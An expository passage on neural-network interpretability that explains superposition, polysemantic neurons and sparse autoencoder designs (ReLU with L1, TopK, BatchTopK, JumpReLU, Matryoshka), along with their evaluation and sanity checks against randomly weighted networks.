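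Real layers use the nonlinearity to compute new things, so a better test is a task that requires it. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained model used exactly this solution. They then gave the model 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each neuron still represented a single feature when each feature was present 30% of the time. A few neurons became slightly mixed at 10%, and all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

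One of these models concentrated the interference between two inputs where it could easily cancel it. A shared neuron computed ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and passed half its value to the first output and twice its value to the second. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives only a small error of ¼. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's value is 2, and the second output receives 4 when it should receive nothing. A different neuron then strongly suppresses the second output, making it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

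Many neurons in these models had one large weight and several small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron all come from its main feature, and its other features appear only at lower activations. A list of top examples would therefore make the neuron seem to respond to only one feature.

Theoretical work supports the idea that networks can compute this way. Cui and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that superposition helps a network emulate circuits efficiently. But computing can take more neurons than storage. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) showed this for certain families of tasks with sparse yes-or-no inputs, where a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. A count of how many features a layer could hold may therefore overstate how many it can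 use.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A neuron can have several meanings even if a layer has enough neurons for all its features. The simplest case is when the features point between the axes. Take two features with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in a layer with two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. If both are present at strength 1, the layer holds (√2, 0), and its dot product with each direction is 1. Viewed individually, the neurons are just as mixed as those in the triangle. Such mixing is expected in the residual stream, where nothing pushes features to line up with the axes.

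Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call the result incidental polysemanticity. According to Zhao and colleagues, the argument is that a network's random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron even if others are free. Regularisation or noise during training can then leave the two features together. For example, if 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We should therefore expect about five collisions, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features.

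The two explanations make different predictions. If the sharing is accidental, retraining from new random weights should produce different pairings of features, and making the layer much wider should remove most of them. If the sharing is a response to a shortage of neurons, the pairings should depend on which features occur together and should partly persist from one network to another. A wider layer might not reduce the sharing in that case, because it could store more features.

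Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers decide that two inputs are unrelated. A neuron that fires for "bank" in a text about loans and in a text about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much the active neurons overlapped when the same word had two different meanings and when two different words had the same meaning. The same word produced more overlap in every model. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

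They then corrected a standard polysemanticity score for neurons that detect words. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, about 10% of the neurons that the score had flagged were no longer flagged. Ait Hou and Hwa regard this as a lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 clearest detectors of each word. Most of the flagged neurons remained flagged, so the effect does distort the measurements but is far from explaining them completely.

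### Evidence from trained language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k neurons, and varied k for more than 100 features to see how many neurons each feature needed.

The best example from Gurnee and colleagues is a set of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The model receives each term as two tokens, and an early layer has to detect that they form one term. The researchers found many single neurons that fired for the whole term but not for either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors"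 and "International Coven". When the researchers measured that neuron's activations over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the usual list of top examples would not have revealed its other meanings.

Adding up the values of three neurons in one layer almost completely separated "social security" from other phrases. Each neuron also fired for other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these were largely different for each neuron, so only "social security" activated all three enough to give the highest total. The method suits two-word phrases very well because a token can complete only one at a time. This is like x = (1, 0, 0) in the triangle, where only one feature is active and sharing causes no error.

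Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. At least in an idealised model, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases to filter out weak interference. This combination was far more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to have one meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) but by 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). Removing the neuron in this way had little effect on text in other languages. This fits the capacity account, since the language of a text affects the prediction of nearly every word, enough to justify a dedicated neuron. Still, Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that these neurons had a rare second meaning,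 as is also the case for the curve neurons in InceptionV1.

Neurons were not consistently cleaner in larger models. Factual features and programming languages tended to need fewer neurons each as models grew, but the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features also split into several. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

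Other measurements are harder to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each class in a dataset, and found that the sets for favourable and unfavourable IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Some overlap is expected, because two random selections of 30% would share about 30% of their members and the two kinds of review have much in common.

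The pattern across layers is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Elhage and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, and attribute this to complex features being rarer than edges. In language models, the earliest layers are the most polysemantic, and the explanation is that features such as particular word combinations are very rare. Both explanations may be right, but until someone measures how rare the features are, the theory is consistent with either pattern.

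### Superposition or a dense distributed code

In a dense distributed code, most neurons take part in representing most inputs. Such a code produces polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't require more features than neurons, as the rotated pair above shows. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition. Counting how many things each neuron responds to therefore can't distinguish a dense distributed code from superposition.

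Interference would distinguish them, because adding a second feature leaves the reading for the first exact in the rotated pair but halves it in the triangle. Researchers could therefore present independently identifiable features alone and together, and check whether the readings change as expected from the angles between the directions. They would also have to show that the layer contains more readable features than neurons. Shi and colleagues include both conditions in their definition, which requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that reads back every feature to a stated accuracy.

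The sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues provide only part of the evidence for superposition. They found neurons for all 21 compound terms in the early layers of Pythia-1B, but each layer of that model has 8,192 neurons, so 21 directions could easily be at right angles. The case for superposition also depends on the layer handling thousands of other phrases in the same way. That inference is quite plausible, given how many phrases a language model evidently recognises, but it isn't based on a count of them.

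The probes also have trouble with composite features. If a probe needs three neurons to detect a living female soccer player, the neurons might be polysemantic, or each might respond to just one of "living", "female" and "plays soccer". When the feature is a union, such as "athlete", researchers can check whether only one of the neurons fires for each person. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't work for combinations like the soccer player.

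In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition as an open problem. Nobody appears to have run the complete test on a large language model since. The obstacle is that nobody knows the full set of features in a trained network, which is also why Elhage and colleagues invented theirs. Sparse autoencoders can estimate this set, but they can't settle how many features there are, because researchers choose the number of latents in advance.

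## How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders grew out of work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 published a way to learn a dictionary from natural images without labels. Others later combined this idea with the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) recount in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the startup Conjecture used the combination to take apart network activations. Their preliminary results, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, came mainly from artificial activation vectors made up of known features, which the autoencoder recovered. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Soon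 afterwards, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a detailed study of a one-layer language model.

The method leaves the network under study unchanged. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train a network whose neurons have only one meaning each, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain why with a small example. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model predicts the token perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the others. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two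 tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. A separate autoencoder avoids this problem because it is trained to rebuild activation vectors, not to predict tokens.

### Encoding and decoding

Researchers first run a large dataset through the trained network and save the activation vectors of one layer. Bricken and colleagues saved 250 vectors from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them so that every training batch contained vectors from many texts. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of these vectors.

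The autoencoder has one hidden layer, whose units are the latents. There are usually many more of them than there are entries in the activation vector. For an activation vector x (which the formulas for the three-feature example called h), the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wᵀ(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = Dz + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector, b_pre, from x and takes the dot product of the result with each column of W. It then adds a constant for each latent and sets negative results to zero. The resulting list, z, is the sparse code. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is called an atom. The decoder multiplies each atom by the value of its latent, sums the results and adds b_pre back to get the reconstruction, x̂.

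Training adjusts W, D and the two biases to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ. After every training step, the procedure rescales each atom to length one.

### The three-feature example again

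In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose training has found exactly these directions as atoms, the encoder uses the same directions (W = D), and the biases are zero.

| Active features | Activation vector | Sparse code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |

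The encoder does the same calculation as the readout in that example, so its code is correct when only feature 1 is active. When feature 2 is also active, the code's values are half what they should be, and so is the length of the reconstruction. The error comes from the encoder, because the decoder would have produced the correct vector from the code (1, 1, 0).

No other choice of weights and biases would fix this. Latent 1 should equal 1 when feature 1 occurs alone, with feature 2, or with feature 3. The activation vectors for these three cases do not lie on one line. A weighted sum of two coordinates plus a constant can equal 1 at three such points only if it equals 1 everywhere, so latent 1 would also be on when feature 1 is absent.

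Encoders that work in several steps can do better than one-step encoders. Bricken and colleagues tried some classic sparse coding algorithms but decided against them, partly because a one-step encoder scales more easily to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network can't extract from its activations. A one-step encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's MLP layers, so the network can probably detect whatever the encoder can.

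### What each part is for

Good reconstruction alone does not identify the right code. The three atoms in the example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents does not change the reconstruction. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both give (1, 0). Their L1 penalties are λ and 2.5λ, so the loss is lower for the code with one active latent.

Penalising the sum of the latents' values is a workable substitute for penalising the number of active latents directly. The number has no useful gradient for training to follow, because lowering a latent from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change it, whereas the sum falls with any such decrease.

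The atoms must have length one because of the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues note that without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by making the latents smaller and the atoms longer. For example, doubling an atom's length and halving its latent's value halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

The vector b_pre represents what all inputs have in common. After a ReLU, for example, a layer's activations are never negative, so their average is well above zero. Without b_pre, the autoencoder would have to use latents to describe this average for every input. Bricken and colleagues found that autoencoders failed on test problems with such an offset until the bias was applied at both the input and the output. The other bias, b_enc, can be negative, which keeps weak interference from other features from turning a latent on.

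Each latent has two directions, one in W for detecting its feature and one in D, its atom, for adding the feature to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same direction for both, which halves the number of weights and leaves only one direction to interpret. Bricken and colleagues let them differ. In their autoencoder, atoms with similar directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which reduced false signals between related features. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions. The atom is therefore the better guide to what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but it can be a poor guide to what activates the latent.

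### Shrunken values

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small. Suppose a single feature has strength a and no other feature interferes. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at

z = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value is 0.9. This makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, but the loss is 0.19 instead of the 0.2 that the correct value would give. Any feature with a strength below 0.1 disappears from the code. This shrinkage adds to the halving in the example above, which happens even if λ is zero.

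Gao and colleagues tested whether an L1 penalty lowers the values of active latents in trained autoencoders. They kept the atoms and the choice of active latents fixed and readjusted only the latents' values to get the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the penalty, the readjusted values were higher on average than the original ones, as one would expect if the penalty had pushed the original values down.

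Lowering λ reduces shrinkage but also lets more latents activate. On its artificial data, Conjecture found that values of λ across almost a factor of ten worked well. Far above that range, no latents activated. Below it, the reconstruction was good but the atoms didn't match the true features. A real network has no known features to compare the atoms with, so a low reconstruction error can't show that λ is right.

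### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. If a latent's dot product plus its bias is negative for every input, ReLU always outputs zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the latent's weights is then also zero, so training stops updating them.

Dead latents can waste most of the dictionary in a large autoencoder. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated in 10 million tokens.

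Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them at four points during training. They counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. For each dead latent, they picked an activation vector at random, strongly favoring those the autoencoder rebuilt badly, and made it the latent's new atom. They gave the encoder direction only a fifth of the usual length so that the new latent would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others. The procedure still caused sudden jumps in the loss.

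Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. Each latent starts with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so it initially responds to the vectors that its atom can help to rebuild. An additional loss term also trains a group of dead latents, typically 512, to rebuild the part of x that the active latents missed. This gives the dead latents a gradient again and adds only about 10% to the computation. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, 7% were dead at the end of training.

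### TopK and BatchTopK

The TopK autoencoder removes the L1 penalty and with it the cause of shrinkage. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(Wᵀ(x − b_pre))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Makhzani and Frey introduced this design in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. It lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of trying out values of λ. When Gao and colleagues readjusted the latents' values as before, they found no upward bias. TopK autoencoders rebuilt activations better than ReLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents. Readjusting the ReLU autoencoders' values closed only part of this gap, so shrinkage was not their only problem. TopK doesn't fix the halving in the three-feature example, because with k = 2 it still returns (0.5, 0.5, 0).

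Gao and colleagues' method gives every input the same number of latents, which they list among its weaknesses. A comma in an ordinary sentence probably needs fewer latents than a technical term in a legal argument. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For B inputs, the autoencoder keeps the kB largest values in the batch, so the number of latents can vary between inputs.

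Suppose that k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, whose latents have the values (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.3, 0.1, 0) before any are dropped. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. The average is still two per input, but BatchTopK keeps the latent with value 3 instead of the weaker one with value 0.3.

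This makes the code for one input depend on the rest of the batch, which would be awkward when researchers use the finished autoencoder. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the selection after training with a fixed threshold based on the values selected during training. A latent is then active whenever its value exceeds the threshold.

### JumpReLU

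JumpReLU autoencoders use thresholds from the start. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced them to solve a problem with ReLU that would exist even without an L1 penalty. ReLU uses the same cut-off to decide whether a latent is on and to set its value. If the encoder's sum for a latent is about 3 when its feature is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent, a plain ReLU lets the false signals through. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes them but also reduces the correct value from about 3 to about 2.5.

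JumpReLU separates the two decisions. For an encoder sum u and a threshold θ,

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With θ = 0.5, the false signals disappear and the 3 remains a 3. Each latent has its own threshold, which the autoencoder learns. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. This is the direct penalty that ordinary training can't use. A simplified case shows how it differs from L1. If the atoms don't overlap, switching off a latent with the value u adds u² to the squared error and saves λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, and values above it stay as they are. With L1, every value falls by λ/2.

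A slight change to a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given input, so here too the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all inputs changes smoothly, because a few inputs always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from inputs whose encoder sums fall within a very narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if removing latents near it would harm the reconstruction by less than λ, and lowers it otherwise.

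One comparison of designs used Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, with 131,000 latents per autoencoder. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as accurate as those of TopK and more accurate than those of gated autoencoders, an earlier design that also separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

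Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and about as well as JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues had rated TopK best overall in a comparison that included an activation function with the same formula as JumpReLU. The two teams trained the threshold in that formula differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Each team also ranked its own design at or near the top, so the small differences between the three newer designs are less certain than their shared advantage over ReLU with an L1 penalty.

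### Matryoshka autoencoders

All these designs reward sparsity, but the sparsest code is sometimes not the one researchers want. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 add up to the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has length one. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder can add this vector as a fourth atom. One latent then replaces two, and the L1 penalty for the pair falls from 2λ to λ. But latent 1 now stays off whenever feature 2 is also present, so anyone using it to detect feature 1 would miss those cases. Researchers call this kind of gap absorption when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs.

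Large dictionaries allow many such shortcuts. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics texts, where they had expected one latent for the word and others for the subject. They suspected that the L1 penalty was partly responsible. But they also thought that some of these latents might not be mistakes, because the network itself might treat the combinations separately. Adding the effects of "the" and of physics would not give the right predictions for what follows "the" in a physics text.

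Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Their autoencoder contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

L = Σₘ ‖x − (D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ + b_pre)‖²

Here D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ are the first m atoms and latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. If the sizes in our example were three and four, the first three latents would have to rebuild the pair without the fourth, so latents 1 and 2 would need to stay on. Early latents therefore tend to remain general, and later ones can add detail. This constraint can make the full dictionary's reconstruction of x less accurate.

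### A realistic size

Gao and colleagues trained one of their autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where the activation vectors have 768 entries. The autoencoder has 131,072 latents, about 171 for every entry. It uses TopK with k = 32, so one latent in 4,096 is active for any token. The encoder calculates 131,072 dot products to find the 32 active latents, and the decoder then adds up only 32 atoms.

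The two weight tables together contain about 201 million numbers. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so the autoencoder for one layer is larger than the whole model. The 16-million-latent autoencoder was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Most of Bricken and colleagues' detailed analysis concerns a much smaller autoencoder, with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

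### Interpreting a latent

Training produces numbered latents, and people have to work out what each one stands for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two main approaches: finding the inputs that activate a latent most, and changing the network's activations along the direction of that latent's atom.

Bricken and colleagues used both on a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. They looked at examples from the whole range of its values and calculated a score for how likely each piece of text was to be in Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of those that activated the latent. The proportion rose to 98% among tokens with values above 5 and fell to 25% among those that barely activated it. The latent also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), which activated another latent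 instead.

The researchers then calculated the latent's effect on the output. In a model with one layer, this effect is nearly linear, so they could multiply the atom by the weights that lead from the layer to the output. This gives a number for each token in the vocabulary, indicating how much the latent raises or lowers that token's score. The largest increases were for Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to build them.

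To test this in actual texts, they switched the latent off by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the latent's value and dᵢ is its atom. This leaves everything else unchanged, including the part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The model became worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. The output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation.

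The autoencoder receives no information about the network's output during training. So if switching off a latent has the effect we would expect from its top examples, this is independent evidence that the network uses the latent.

The same approach works in larger models, although the effects are harder to calculate in advance. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired almost only on apostrophes, and switching it off mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. Gao and colleagues found a profanity latent in the GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents. Holding it at negative values made the model swear much less, but the model still produced some profanity when copying from the prompt.

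All these examples are unusually easy to check. Bricken and colleagues say they chose theirs for this reason, since a computer can recognise Arabic characters far more easily than, say, text about fantasy games. The examples show how to interpret a latent, but not how often the attempt succeeds.

### Measuring the whole autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. Researchers therefore usually report several measures.

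The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between x and x̂. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation vector, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Another common measure is L0, the average number of active latents per input. Reconstruction error normally falls as L0 rises, because more active latents allow a better reconstruction. A fair comparison of two autoencoders therefore needs the same L0 for both, or a curve of each one's error across many L0 values.

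An autoencoder can score extremely well on both reconstruction and sparsity without revealing anything about how the network represents information. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation vector, and so reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent.

How often a latent fires can also help indicate whether it is interpretable. In some of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, the latents fell into two groups by firing frequency. In one run, latents in the more active group typically fired on about one token in 100,000, and those in the rarer group on about one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group were, which suggests that the rare ones were by-products of training.

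A small reconstruction error may still remove something that the network needs. To test this, researchers replace x with x̂ while the network is running, let the remaining layers do their work and measure how much the network's own loss rises. Many studies express the result as the share of the loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the network's normal loss, L_rec is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the vector. For example, if these are 3, 3.2 and 13, the share is (13 − 3.2)/(13 − 3), or 98%.

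Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, measured against a baseline in which the residual stream is set to zero. That baseline damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They also found that, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

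## Whether the learned latents are clearer than neurons

Replacing 512 neurons with 4,096 latents is only worthwhile if the latents are easier to understand. Two papers from 2023 argued that they are, and much of the later work on sparse autoencoders builds on those papers. Bricken and colleagues compared latents and neurons directly in their one-layer language model. Cunningham and colleagues called the features they found "highly interpretable" in their paper's title. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. Few people now doubt that latents get better ratings than neurons, but researchers disagree about what those ratings show.

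### Ratings by a person and by a language model

In Bricken and colleagues' main comparison, one co-author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The researchers divided each unit's range of values, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, so that the ratings didn't depend only on the examples with the highest values. The rater proposed an explanation for each unit and scored each interval against it. The score depended on his confidence in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the unit's effect on the model's next-token predictions.

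A human rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval for latents scored 12. The researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. Intervals of high activation fitted the hypotheses better than those of low activation, possibly because some atoms point in a slightly different direction from the feature they should represent.

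The gap is large, but the sample is small and only one person rated it. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who has spent months with both kinds of unit could often guess which kind he is looking at.

Two automatic tests ranked latents above neurons. In the first, which used OpenAI's method, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predicted and actual activations. Half of the excerpts came from across the unit's activation range, so Claude had to do more than tell strong activations from zero. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

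In the second test, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a unit makes a given output token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a more demanding test of the explanations because Claude had written them from the inputs alone.

Before making these comparisons, the researchers removed 168 dead latents and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. These made up 11% of the dictionary, and including them would have lowered the average. Excluding them is defensible when describing working latents, but it makes the dictionary as a whole look clearer than it is.

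### Features without a neuron

Bricken and colleagues checked whether several latents were just cleaned-up copies of neurons, which would make their better ratings less interesting. For each latent, they found the neuron whose values correlated most with it. The best match for a latent that responds to Hebrew script had a correlation of only 0.1. They also searched the top examples of all the neurons for Hebrew characters and found none, so someone who read through the neurons one by one would not have learned that the layer represents Hebrew.

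Similarly, for a latent for DNA sequences, DNA made up a tiny part of what activated the most closely correlated neuron, and the neuron with the largest weight in the latent's atom had no DNA among its top examples. For a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, the closest neuron had a correlation of 0.18 and also responded to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Anthropic had previously found a neuron for base64 in a different model, so a feature that is spread over many neurons in one network can have its own neuron in another.

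In the best-known example from vision, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 in 2024 and found curve detectors that were missing among the network's neurons. This result is particularly useful because, if the family of curve neurons has a gap, researchers can predict which angle the missing detector should respond to and test it in the same way as the others. They cannot make such a prediction for most latents in a language model.

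### Networks with random weights

Latents can get high ratings without reflecting much of what a network has learned. Text is full of recognisable patterns, and a network's activations inherit some of them even if its weights are random. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight table in their model and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of program code or mathematical text, in ways the researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would produce.

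Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger version of this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each. The versions differed in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and in their other weights.

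| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised completely | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
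| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

The control has trained weights, but its inputs are meaningless because the same word gets a different vector each time it appears, so its latents should be impossible to explain.

For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. The researchers measured its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

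In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for the two. In the smallest models, the explanation scores did differ, which may be why Bricken and colleagues, whose model had only one layer, could tell trained from random so easily.

It is easier to see how this can happen if we imagine a network that only multiplies its input by random weights. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and D is a dictionary. After multiplication by a table W, it becomes

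Wx = (WD)z

The code z is unchanged and only the dictionary is different. If z records which word is present, an autoencoder trained on Wx can still find a latent for each common word. "Fires on the word nature" perfectly explains when such a latent fires, but not what the network does with the word.

The nonlinearities in real networks may add to the effect. Heap and colleagues passed artificial vectors through a small random network and found that autoencoders could then rebuild even unstructured noise from fewer active latents. They do not claim to know whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure in the text or create some of their own.

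Entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, the researchers calculated the entropy of its total activation across the different tokens in its top examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy together with a good explanation score is evidence that a latent represents more than a single word. High entropy alone doesn't prove abstraction, since the meaningless control had the highest entropy.

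Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess and other board games that got a different result. Autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained game-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because words are rare and already correspond to concepts. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare and doesn't have its own token.

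Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that trained networks contain only what random ones do. A high explanation score shows that a latent follows a recognisable pattern in the input, but it can't show that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network and makes part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three such versions, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

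- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder, so it decides when to use each atom but not where the atom points.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for detecting features. Training can adjust the thresholds and the atoms, but the main thing that determines when a latent fires is random.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms. Training can move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

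The researchers compared the autoencoders on reconstruction, explanation scores and two further tests. In the first, sparse probing, they chose the one latent that best separated examples of a concept from other texts and trained a simple classifier on its value. The concepts included professions, news topics and programming languages.

The second test intervenes on the model's activations. The model processes a statement such as "Paris is in France", and the autoencoder encodes the activation vector at "Paris". It does the same for "Tokyo" in another text. The researchers then copy the values of a set of latents, selected by training, from Tokyo's code into Paris's. The decoded result replaces the original vector in the model. If the selected latents represent only the country, the model should continue as if Paris were in Japan but still have its inhabitants speak French. The score averages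 how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

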